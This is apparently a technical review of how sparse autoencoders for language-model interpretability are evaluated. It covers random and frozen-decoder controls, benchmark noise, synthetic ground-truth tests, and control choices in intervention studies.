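Even a limit of 0.95 lets a latent come more than four times as close to a feature as it would by chance. A good score under that limit would be more impressive than one under a limit of 0.80, but it still wouldn't come from random directions.

The published scores indicate that letting the decoder directions turn matters. On layer 12, the isotropic frozen decoder and the soft-frozen decoder start from the same kind of random directions, and both have a trainable encoder. They differ only in that the soft-frozen decoder's directions can turn by up to 37 degrees. For BatchTopK, this raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785, which closes 84% of the gap to the fully trained SAE, and raises the RAVEL score from 0.562 to 0.728.

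On this layer, the soft-frozen BatchTopK decoder reconstructs far better than the isotropic frozen decoder but scored lower on probing with five latents (0.723 versus 0.768). On Llama, letting the decoder's directions turn improved probing instead (0.848 versus 0.779). The paper's argument about nearly random directions doesn't explain this reversal.

The soft-frozen control shows that a high RAVEL score doesn't require decoder directions close to true features, since no soft-frozen latent can have one. It doesn't show that an SAE can get such a score without learning, because the control has learned an entire encoder and may have turned every decoder direction a good part of the way toward something meaningful.

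### The lazy-training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen control because they noticed that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training steps, when most decoder directions had barely moved from their random start. Explained variance was 0.86 at the end of training. After 10% of the steps, it was 0.82, and the cosines between the decoder directions and their starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8.

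They suspect that SAEs undergo lazy training, a term from the theory of wide neural networks. A network trains lazily if its output changes a great deal while its weights stay close to their initial values. A lazily trained SAE would reduce its reconstruction error by slightly adjusting tens of thousands of random directions, without turning any of them into the direction of a real feature. They think the success of the soft-frozen decoder strongly supports this idea.

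Some independent evidence is consistent with this. If two SAEs start from different random directions and each turns a latent toward the same feature until the latent's cosine with its starting direction is 0.8, the two latents will have a cosine of about 0.36 with each other, well above the level for random directions. However, in the limited-compute runs of *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, the similarity between decoders from different seeds could stay close to the random level after reconstruction seemed to have converged. Those decoders had not turned toward the same directions.

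The hypothesis is weaker as an account of fully trained SAEs. The published measurements of decoder movement stop at 10% of training, or about 50 million tokens. Over the remaining 90%, the unexplained variance falls by more than a fifth, from 0.18 to 0.14, and the decoder directions could change considerably. Some agreement between seeds emerges in SAEs trained for longer. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which about 30% of features recurred across training runs.

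Korznikov and colleagues call the changes "vanishingly small", but a direction whose cosine with its starting direction is 0.8 has 36% of its squared length perpendicular to that start. Measuring what the directions turn toward would be more direct. If the new components recur across seeds, or fit known concepts better than the starting directions did, they are learned features in a noisy form. If they don't, the lazy-training account gains support. The researchers have already trained the SAEs needed for this test, and could isolate the new components by subtracting each latent's starting direction from its final one.

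### Two studies with nearly the same gap and opposite verdicts

For benchmarks that use only the encoder, the frozen encoder is almost the same control as Chanin's matched random encoder, which is entirely untrained. Both have random encoder directions, and the main difference is that the frozen encoder's thresholds are learned.

| | Frozen encoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | Matched random encoder (Chanin) |
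|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE for comparison | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
| Width | 73,728 | 16,384 |
| L0 | 160 | About 125 |
| Firing thresholds | Learned | One, calibrated |
| Decoder | Trained | Random |
| Sources of texts for probing | Five | Three |
| Repetitions | Three training seeds | Three scorings of one SAE |
| Probing at k = 5, trained and control | 0.849 and 0.731 | 0.858 and 0.744 |
| RAVEL, trained and control | 0.720 and 0.641 | 0.697 and 0.291 |

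The probing gaps are 0.118 and 0.114, and the controls achieve 66% and 68% of the trained SAEs' gain over chance. These results are close even though the two studies used very different SAEs, which suggests that learned thresholds and more than four times as many latents do little to help a random encoder at probing. However, the effects of the differences in setup could have partly cancelled out.

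Yet the two papers describe this result in opposite terms because they apply different standards. Korznikov and colleagues call the frozen controls competitive with trained SAEs, while Chanin counts the result as a pass for the benchmark. Chanin asks whether the gap is larger than the noise from rescoring the same SAE, and a gap of 0.114 clearly is. Korznikov and colleagues expect a trained SAE to be far ahead of the control if it has found real features, and they can reasonably conclude that it isn't when the control gets two-thirds of the gain.

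Both descriptions fit the data, but a reader who sees only the verdicts could conclude that the experiments conflict. For five-latent probing, "competitive" is the more misleading word, since a trained SAE makes far fewer errors (15% compared with 27%). But "passes" is also misleading, because most of the score above chance doesn't depend on a learned encoder.

The two controls do differ on RAVEL, where the frozen encoder scores 0.641 and the random control 0.291. Random firing patterns are evidently not enough to ruin an edit, which Chanin's experiment couldn't determine. With a decoder trained to fit it, a random encoder supports edits that score only 0.08 below those of a fully trained SAE.

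A score of 0.641 also requires some selectivity, because the edit has to change the country while leaving the language alone. Making no edit would score about 0.5, and so would copying every latent from Tokyo, which would at best turn Paris into Tokyo entirely. The frozen encoder has no latents trained to separate country from language, but RAVEL uses labelled examples to choose which of the 73,728 latents to copy. Given a decoder that maps the copied values back to sensible activations, this selection probably accounts for much of the score.

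The comparison can't show exactly how much the trained decoder contributes, because the two controls also differ in width, L0 and thresholds. A test that isolates the decoder would keep Chanin's random encoder unchanged, train only a decoder for it, and run RAVEL again. Since the encoder is fixed and the decoder is linear, fitting the decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem and wouldn't need a long training run.

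### Frozen decoders outside language models

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) used the frozen-decoder control in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAEs encode vectors that each summarize a year of satellite images of a 10-metre square of land. The vectors from AlphaEarth, a Google model, have 64 entries, and the main SAEs have 1,024 latents, of which 16 are active on average.

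They compared each latent with published maps of land cover, roads and similar properties, which they sorted into 20 groups of concepts. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the SAE latents matched at most one group, while the median entry of the original vector matched 12. The latents also varied over shorter distances on the ground. An SAE with a frozen random decoder also had both properties. The trained SAEs differed only in reconstruction, leaving one-eighth as much of the variance unexplained.

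The reconstruction gap is larger than in Gemma, where, on layer 12, the frozen decoder left about three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE. In both cases, the control comes closest to the trained SAE on the measures people use as signs of meaning. A low number of matching concepts is an especially weak sign of meaning here, because most of the SAE's latents matched no concepts.

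Benson and colleagues conclude that the two shared properties follow from sparsity, but their control doesn't quite establish this because its encoder was trained. The properties could come from sparsity alone or from a trained encoder working with random decoder directions. A matched random encoder would distinguish these explanations, and it would take almost no compute to run because the vectors have only 64 entries.

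Other tests do separate frozen decoders from trained ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a test by Makelov and colleagues based on indirect object identification, in which a language model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Researchers use the SAE to control the model's answer by making a few changes, and a frozen decoder does worse than trained dictionaries. The ties reported by Korznikov and colleagues may therefore be specific to the benchmarks they chose.

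### How the paper's conclusion changed

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concludes in its abstract that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary posted alongside that version more bluntly calls SAEs "barely better than random baselines".

The abstract listed by ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has the same three pairs of headline scores but a different conclusion. It describes the evaluation metrics as "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features" and presents the controls as a protocol for others to reuse. Its claim about the synthetic experiment is also narrower, covering three of the four SAE designs tested rather than SAEs in general.

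The two versions differ partly in emphasis. The first already warned that current evaluation practices may be insufficient and said it was not offering a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm, and the blunt summary also named weak metrics as its main lesson. But most people read and cite the abstract. Someone who believes the first abstract might stop using SAEs, while someone who believes the second would keep them and look for better tests.

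The later conclusion fits the experiments better. The true features of real activations are unknown, so a control that scores as well as a trained SAE can discredit the score without showing what the SAE has learned. But the revised abstract still uses the word "match", which is too strong for probing. The revised paper's checklist gives better advice, which is to read the gap on each metric separately instead of looking for a single verdict.

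## Whether a benchmark that rejects random encoders can rank trained ones

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to decide whether a new activation function or sparsity penalty improves on the old one, and those differences are much smaller than the gap between a trained SAE and a random one. On sae-probes, the matched random encoder scored 0.136 below the trained SAE. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which also probes on 113 datasets, widening BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised their single-latent accuracy by only about 0.006. A benchmark could therefore detect the gap between trained and random encoders every time and still miss a difference as small as the one between these widths.

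### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin measured reseed noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores came from the benchmark. The SAE was the Gemma Scope one with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Benchmark | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
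| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 deleted | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
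| TPP, 50 deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2. With σ known exactly, a difference would need to exceed 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. But five runs give only a rough estimate, s, so the calculation uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose cutoff is 2.776 instead of 1.96:

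smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Suppose two SAEs score 0.800 and 0.805 on sae-probes with k = 5. The standard deviation is 0.002, so the threshold is 0.008, and the gap of 0.005 is too small to show that the second SAE is better.

Scoring each SAE several times lowers the threshold. With S scorings of each, Chanin's formula replaces √2 with √(2/S) and uses the t cutoff for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The threshold is then 2.27 s for three scorings and 1.46 s for five. The paper's text gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which don't follow from the formula and would make researchers too confident. By the formula, three scorings of each SAE would be just enough to detect the gap of 0.005.

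Standard deviations vary by up to a factor of about two between SAEs, so when scores are close it's better to measure the noise on the SAEs being compared. On the 16,384-latent Gemma Scope SAE, for example, single-latent sparse probing had a standard deviation of 0.004 instead of 0.009.

RAVEL's overall score varies far less than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Those two scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Evidently a run that changes the target attribute more often also disturbs the other attributes more, and the two effects nearly cancel in the average, so reporting the cause score alone loses this stability.

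For autointerp, reseeding misses the largest sources of uncertainty, because it leaves the collection of texts and the judge unchanged. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* estimated that SAE design never accounted for more than 11% of the variance in scores. It reached 11% for detection scores on the language model Apertus-8B, where the choice of text collection accounted for 50%. A difference between autointerp scores from two papers is therefore weak evidence about the SAEs, even if it's several times larger than 0.016.

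Some differences between designs are large enough to detect despite these problems. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces BeFOND, an SAE that computes its latents over several steps instead of one. At the largest width, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL and BatchTopK scored 0.748, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.004 across separately trained SAEs.

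### Scores that fall as an SAE trains

Chanin next trained four deliberately different SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100. Chanin then ran every benchmark on snapshots saved during training.

Reconstruction, both probing benchmarks, autointerp and RAVEL's overall score improved throughout. TPP and SCR both fell for all four SAEs when the evaluator deleted 50 or more latents. With ten or fewer deletions, TPP improved for all four. SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs with ten deletions, the standard setting, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

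A random-encoder control would not reveal this decline, because an SAE well past its peak still beats the control easily. With ten latents deleted, random encoders score about zero on SCR, so the score has to rise early in training before it can decline. Chanin concludes that the declines imply the absurd result that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That goes slightly too far, because the trends leave out the first 100 million tokens, but they do show that a partly trained SAE can outscore the finished one.

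The decline is evidence against the benchmark only if the SAE was improving. Longer training might spread a concept such as gender over more latents, in which case the falling SCR score would reflect a real loss. There is no way to check this with the language model, which is one reason to turn to synthetic data below.

Researchers still use SCR and TPP. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports both scores with between 2 and 100 latents deleted, a range that includes settings where Chanin found declines. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the audit weakens architecture comparisons that depend on these benchmarks. Some evidence still favors Matryoshka SAEs, since they also do well on RAVEL and on a test of absorption. Absorption is a failure in which a general latent doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more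 specific latent activates instead.

### Four nearly identical SAEs

Choosing a hyperparameter is harder than telling BatchTopK from Matryoshka. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in n, the number of smaller dictionary sizes included in the loss at each training step. The variants used values of n from one to four, with three seeds each, and each of the 12 SAEs trained on 300 million tokens.

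With this design, the variance of a score splits into three parts: differences between variants, between training seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same run. Only the first helps in choosing a variant. In simulations of pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so Chanin took 20% as the threshold for a clear difference. Seven of 34 metrics exceeded it. They are the first seven rows of the table, followed by some that did not.

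| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of live latents | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Cosine similarity of reconstruction | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, overall | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 deleted | 10% | 13% | 77% |
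| SCR, 10 deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Sparse probing separated the trained SAE from the random encoder by nearly ten times the smallest difference it can reliably detect. When it is used to compare trained SAEs, however, most of the variance in its scores comes from the training seed. Rescoring the same SAE cannot reduce that noise, so a researcher has to train each variant with several seeds.

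RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. The simulation treated every snapshot as independent, but snapshots from the same run share that run's peculiarities. A stricter test compares the differences between variants with the differences between training seeds. Its p-value, calculated from the shares in the table, is about 0.01 or lower for the two sae-probes scores but about 0.1 for RAVEL.

For sae-probes, the largest share of the variation comes from differences between snapshots. Some of this is real improvement during training, but averaging the score over several late snapshots should remove much of the rest. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks for language models, found consistent improvements from this kind of averaging.

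The metrics with a clear signal also rank different variants first. The variant with n = 1 had the best reconstruction in all three seeds, while the one with n = 2 scored highest on five-latent sae-probes in all three. Across the metrics informative enough to compare, the average pairwise rank correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Both figures are rough because each comes from ranking only four SAEs. Chanin acknowledges that the runs may have been too short for the variants to separate fully, and all the runs used one layer of one language model.

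Two metrics for SAEs trained on image models can both distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one, yet rank the trained ones differently. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on image representations from CLIP and compared their latents with human labels, such as a bird's striped belly. One score measures how well latents' firing overlaps with a label. The other uses photographs edited to change only one attribute, and measures whether the matching latents switch on or off with the change. Both scores were clearly lower for an untrained SAE. But across TopK SAEs of different sizes, tested on the bird photographs, the overlap score rose up to 2,048 latents, while the editing score peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply.

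### Comparing scores with known features

Benchmarks can rank two SAEs differently even when noise is low. Over five scorings each, the 16,384-latent Gemma Scope SAE scored higher than the 65,000-latent one on sae-probes (0.806 versus 0.800), sparse probing (0.871 versus 0.852) and SCR (0.287 versus 0.174). The wider SAE scored higher on autointerp (0.839 versus 0.820) and RAVEL (0.706 versus 0.696). Reseed noise is too small to explain any of these differences. The benchmarks may measure different strengths, or some may measure the wrong thing.

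To find out, Chanin used an artificial dataset whose true features are known, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built in *SynthSAEBench* from 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is. Features at the same branch are never active together. Some features fire on up to 40% of samples and others on as few as 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active per sample.

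Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven values of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because real SAEs are probably too narrow as well. Chanin assumed these SAEs would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The panel also included three damaged copies of one SAE (random weights with and without matched L0, and a permuted decoder) and an oracle whose decoder directions are the first 4,096 true features and whose encoder returns their exact activations.

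The benchmarks needed synthetic versions too. A probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. Features beyond the first 4,096 served as a negative control, because the SAE doesn't track them and its quality should not affect their scores. Autointerp and RAVEL need real text, so they have no synthetic version, and whether their scores agree with the ground truth remains untested.

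The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark's scores and GT-MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A correlation of 1 means the benchmark ranks the SAEs in the same order as GT-MCC.

| Benchmark | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing (k = 1, 4, 16), one learned feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combination of learned features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
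| Probing, one unlearned feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 deleted), learned features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, unlearned features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 deleted), learned features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracks SAE quality well here. TPP tracks quality better on features the SAEs were not expected to learn than on those they were, which is the opposite of what a benchmark should do. It does best on learned features with 500 deletions, but its score at that setting also fell during training on Gemma. SCR tracks quality reasonably well at its standard setting but ranks SAEs in nearly the opposite order with 500 deletions. This supports the view that SCR's decline on Gemma came from the benchmark and not from worsening SAEs.

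With ten latents deleted, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs also scored higher on SCR than the oracle, although the oracle is a perfect SAE for this data. The cause may be the fixed number of deletions. If one latent captures the unwanted feature exactly, deleting nine more can only remove other information. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents would lose less. A comparison between trained and random SAEs could not have revealed this fault, because it appears only at the top of the scale.

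Probing has a milder problem there. It would score trained SAEs far above a random encoder, but it gives the best and worst of them nearly the same score. With k = 16, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single learned features, while their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sixteen imperfect latents together can identify a feature that none of them matches well. A stricter test uses each latent alone to detect its closest feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the best SAEs reached an F1 score (a balance of missed and false detections) of about 0.88 on this test, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes on the raw activations.

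Random controls can make a benchmark look better at ranking trained SAEs than it is. On a version of the data with all firing rates halved, probing had a rank correlation of 0.68 with GT-MCC across nine SAEs, but four of the nine were the damaged copies and the oracle. Among the five trained SAEs, the correlation was 0.00. Five SAEs are very few, and Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between GT-MCC and L0 on that data. Still, a correlation meant to show that a benchmark can rank trained SAEs should include only trained SAEs.

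It is uncertain how far these results carry over to language models. Every synthetic feature is a straight direction by construction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. SCR was very sensitive to such details. At its standard setting, its correlation with GT-MCC among trained SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the data, although each altered version had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. A failure on this data is more informative than a success, because a benchmark that penalizes a perfect SAE under ideal conditions has a fault that needs explaining, while one that works there might still fail on Gemma.

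### A floor, a ceiling and cases in between

Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained SAE's overlap score as a floor and plot the result against a supervised probe's score as a ceiling. To test whether a benchmark can rank trained SAEs, researchers also need cases between the floor and the ceiling whose order they know in advance.

Researchers in other fields have built such cases. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. It randomized the classifier's layers one after another, starting from the output, and found that two methods gave the same picture no matter how many layers had been randomized. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) tests methods for scoring explanations by applying a minor disturbance and a disruptive one. The score should stay about the same after the minor disturbance and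 change after the disruptive one.

For SAEs, the closest equivalent is in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which builds new SAEs from latents that recur often or rarely across training runs. The SAE built from the most recurrent latents scored slightly higher than standard ones on single-latent probing and autointerp and slightly lower on SCR and TPP. But latents that recur more often aren't necessarily better, so these SAEs have no known correct ranking.

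A graded series of damaged encoders would have one. What follows is a suggestion, not a published method. The researcher takes a trained SAE and turns each latent's encoder direction w by an angle α toward a random direction r perpendicular to it:

w(α) = w cos α + r sin α

Here w and r have length one. The decoder directions turn by the same angle, each toward its own random direction. The researcher then resets each latent's threshold to restore its original firing rate. At 0 degrees the SAE is unchanged, and at 90 degrees it is a random encoder matched latent by latent.

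On synthetic data, turning a decoder direction multiplies its cosine with the true feature by about cos α. Starting from the best GT-MCC in Chanin's panel, the series would look roughly like this:

| Angle | Expected GT-MCC |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.79 |
| 10° | 0.78 |
| 20° | 0.74 |
| 30° | 0.68 |
| 45° | 0.56 |
| 90° | 0.15 (chance matches) |

Trained SAEs all lie between 0 and 45 degrees, so most of the steps should go there. The useful result for each benchmark is the smallest angle at which its score drops by more than its smallest reliable difference. A benchmark whose score first drops this much at 45 degrees can reject random encoders but probably can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. The same series would work on Gemma, where it could also test autointerp and RAVEL, but the steps would have no GT-MCC.

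Random turning only adds noise, but real SAEs also fail systematically, for example by merging related features. A second series could start from the oracle and gradually blend each feature's activations and decoder direction with those of its parent in the tree. This series would also help show what is wrong with SCR. If trained SAEs outscore the oracle because they spread features over several latents, SCR should rise during the first few steps of blending.

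## Using the control to credit a gain to learned features

An SAE is often one step in a larger method. If the method works well, the gain may come from the latents the SAE learned or from the other steps. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by swapping in a matched random encoder and leaving every other step unchanged.

Yang and colleagues did this for their method of matching symbols across systems. One of its tasks is to find the Metamath version of a theorem written in Lean 4. Lean 4 and Metamath are both formal languages for proofs that a computer can check, but they look very different.

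### How the matching method works

The method has four steps.

1. A language model reads each symbol in its own context, such as the full statement of a theorem.
2. The SAE encodes the activation vector at each of the symbol's tokens, and the method averages these codes.
3. The method multiplies each latent's average activation by a weight that is higher for rarer latents.
4. It ranks the candidates in the other system by the cosine between their weighted codes and the query's.

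The weight in step 3 comes from search engines, which use it to give rare words more influence than words like "the":

weight = max(0, log(N / (1 + n)))

Here N is the number of symbols in the collection and n is the number on which the latent fires. With 500 symbols, a latent that fires on all of them gets a weight of zero, one that fires on 249 gets 0.69, and one that fires on four gets 4.6.

The main score is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the correct match comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. On Lean to Metamath, the full method scored 0.661 with Gemma-2-9B, while comparing the model's ordinary activation vectors scored 0.210.

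The random encoder had the same width as the trained SAE, 131,072 latents, and an L0 about 4% lower.

### Two factors and four combinations

The researchers tested both encoders with and without the rarity weights, and the table gives the results for some of the tasks. HOL Light is another proof system. The three language tasks match foreign terms about conferences to English ones. NELL and DBpedia are databases of facts.

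| Task | Ordinary activations | Random, unweighted | Random, weighted | Learned, unweighted | Learned, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Chinese to English | 0.650 | 0.482 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Russian to English | 0.644 | 0.448 | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.765 |
| Arabic to English | 0.595 | 0.368 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.722 |
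| NELL to DBpedia | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| Code, seven languages | 0.454 | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

On Lean to Metamath, weighting raises the learned code's score by 0.566 but lowers the random code's by 0.010. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

(0.661 − 0.095) − (0.146 − 0.156) = 0.576

The gain therefore comes almost entirely from combining learned latents with rarity weights. A researcher who tested only the unweighted codes would have concluded that learned latents do worse than random ones at this task.

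On the language tasks, the weighted random code also beats the unweighted learned code in all three languages, scoring 0.542 to 0.252 in Russian, so learned latents alone can't explain the full method's success. Nor can weighting alone, since the weighted random code scores below ordinary activations on every task in the study.

The trained SAE needs the weights because a few of its latents fire on almost all text. One of them, described as "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of tokens in a large collection of text. Without weighting, it was among the five largest contributors to the cosine in 99% of the correct matches that Yang and colleagues analysed, and weighting reduced that to none.

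For example, the correct match for the Chinese term for "fee" is "fee for conference". The unweighted learned code ranked it 40th, and the notation latent supplied 53% of the cosine. After weighting, a latent for fees and payments supplied 88%, and the correct match ranked first. A random encoder is very unlikely to have a latent for fees. Its rare latents fire on more or less arbitrary inputs, so giving them more weight probably amplifies noise along with any useful signal.

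The random encoder may have been weaker than it should have been, because its uniform threshold left many latents dead or nearly dead. Rarity weights could make this worse by favouring latents that hardly ever fire. Better calibration is unlikely to close the gap of 0.5 on the proof tasks, but it might matter on NELL to DBpedia, where the gap is 0.075.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

Yang and colleagues added the random encoder after they had their main results, but they wrote down how they would interpret the comparison before they ran it. If the full method was significantly better than the weighted random code on at least 12 of 16 comparisons, they would keep the paper's title, which credits SAEs. If the random code was within noise of the full method on at least eight, they would instead describe their contribution as rarity weighting of sparse codes. The rule did not cover nine,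 ten or eleven wins for the full method.

The full method won 16 of 17 comparisons (the paper doesn't explain the extra one) and tied on C#. It also won all three comparisons on biomedical tasks added later.

A weakness of counting significant wins is that large and small wins count the same. Seven of the 17 comparisons are programming languages from one benchmark, most with thousands of queries, so a gap of only 0.012 for JavaScript counts as a full win. But the conclusion would still hold if a win required a gap of at least 0.05, which would leave 13 wins out of 17, just above the required three-quarters.

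Without a rule, researchers can describe similar results in opposite ways, as Korznikov et al. and Chanin did with nearly equal probing gaps. A rule also makes it harder to ignore an unwelcome result. Yang et al. decided that if calculating the rarity weights from a separate library of theorems lowered the score by more than 0.05, they would count that as a limitation. The Metamath score fell from 0.661 to 0.588, and they reported the drop as a limitation.

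The rule should also specify the data. On a task of matching columns between tables, a subset of 59 table pairs led to the opposite conclusion from the full set of 551. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether switching off matching latents from different SAEs has the same effect. As another safeguard, it used one layer of an image model to develop the test and fit a prediction rule beforehand.

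### Why ordinary activations are also needed as a baseline

Beating a random encoder shows that the learned latents contribute something, but not that the SAE is worth using. On Lean to HOL Light, the unweighted learned code beats both random codes, but it scores 0.493, compared with 0.539 for ordinary activations. Ordinary activations are therefore the better choice of those two methods.

The choice of baseline also changes how large a gain looks. On Lean to Metamath, the full method scores 0.515 higher than the weighted random code and 0.451 higher than ordinary activations, but only 0.046 higher than a method that uses no neural network and just compares the words in the two statements, giving rarer words more weight. On code, the word-based method scores slightly higher than the full method (0.468 versus 0.464).

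A fair comparison also requires correcting ordinary activations, which share a common component that makes unrelated symbols look similar. A simple correction, subtracting the mean and removing the direction of greatest variance, raises their score on Chinese to English from 0.650 to 0.760, slightly above the full method's 0.754. The learned latents clearly matter within the SAE method on that task, but a method without an SAE does just as well.

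Yang and colleagues also tried stronger corrections. They set another rule in advance, under which they would drop their claim about the common component if any single correction came within noise of the full method on at least eight of 16 comparisons. They report that none did.

That result needs rechecking. For the seven programming languages, the significance tests list the full method's scores as 0.979 to 0.994, but elsewhere the paper reports 0.405 to 0.485. The tests seem to have mixed two metrics. The correction that removes the 36 directions of greatest variance averages 0.461 on this benchmark, almost the same as the full method's 0.464, and also ties on both database tasks. If enough of the seven languages are ties, this correction would reach eight. The comparisons with the random encoder don't have this problem.

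### When L0 is the wrong quantity to match

Matching L0 makes sense for claims about how much useful information a code carries, but claims about changes to a model's activations need other controls.

One such claim is that an SAE's reconstruction errors are unusually harmful to the language model. Replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction shifts the vector, and any shift of the same length would change the model's predictions somewhat, so the obvious control is a random shift of that length. This control has no latents, so there is no L0 to match.

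Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, ran this comparison on about two million tokens, using KL divergence to measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities. They confirmed an earlier finding that SAE reconstruction errors, which researchers had called pathological, change the predictions much more than equally long moves in isotropic random directions.

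An isotropic random move, even one matched in length to the SAE error, mostly misses the directions in which activations vary most. Lee and Heimersheim therefore drew pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as the activations and moved along the difference between them. With this control, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the random moves had nearly equal effects, although the results varied between layers.

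They also found a flaw in an earlier control that had used the right covariance. That control moved the original activation toward a random one, which partly erased the original. The erasure has a large effect of its own, so the control was too strong.

The choice of control also affected the test of individual latents. Moving along an SAE's decoder directions always changed the output more than moving in isotropic directions. Compared with the covariance-based control, the effect was larger or smaller depending on the SAE's type and L0.

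Claims about groups of latents raise a similar problem. Suppose changing six latents shifts a model's preference between "is" and "are" more than changing six random latents does. The groups are the same size, but changing the first may simply affect the model more overall.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, matched the strength of two such interventions. They took pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and transferred the difference in the activations of a group of latents from one sentence to the other. Then they scaled down the change from the six agreement latents until its KL divergence equalled that of six random latents, about 0.0011.

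At equal strength, the agreement latents shifted the gap between the model's raw scores for "is" and "are" by 0.730 on average, while the random latents shifted it by 0.098. The agreement latents had the larger effect on 24 of the 25 inputs where matching succeeded. This is good evidence that the agreement latents' effect is more specific to the verb, but only for a weak intervention. Neither group changed which verb the model preferred, the test used only one random group, and matching failed on the other nine inputs.

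Even the choice between two sensible measures of strength can change the result. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the latents fixed and compared two ways of calculating their activations. The effects differed by 0.181 on average across 304 inputs when they matched the length of the resulting changes, but by 0.021 when they matched KL divergence.

Dropping failed matches can also bias a comparison. In a test with 504 inputs, matching failed on 26. The average difference in effect before matching was 1.975 on those 26 and 0.752 on the rest, so dropping the failures would have excluded inputs with larger differences on average.

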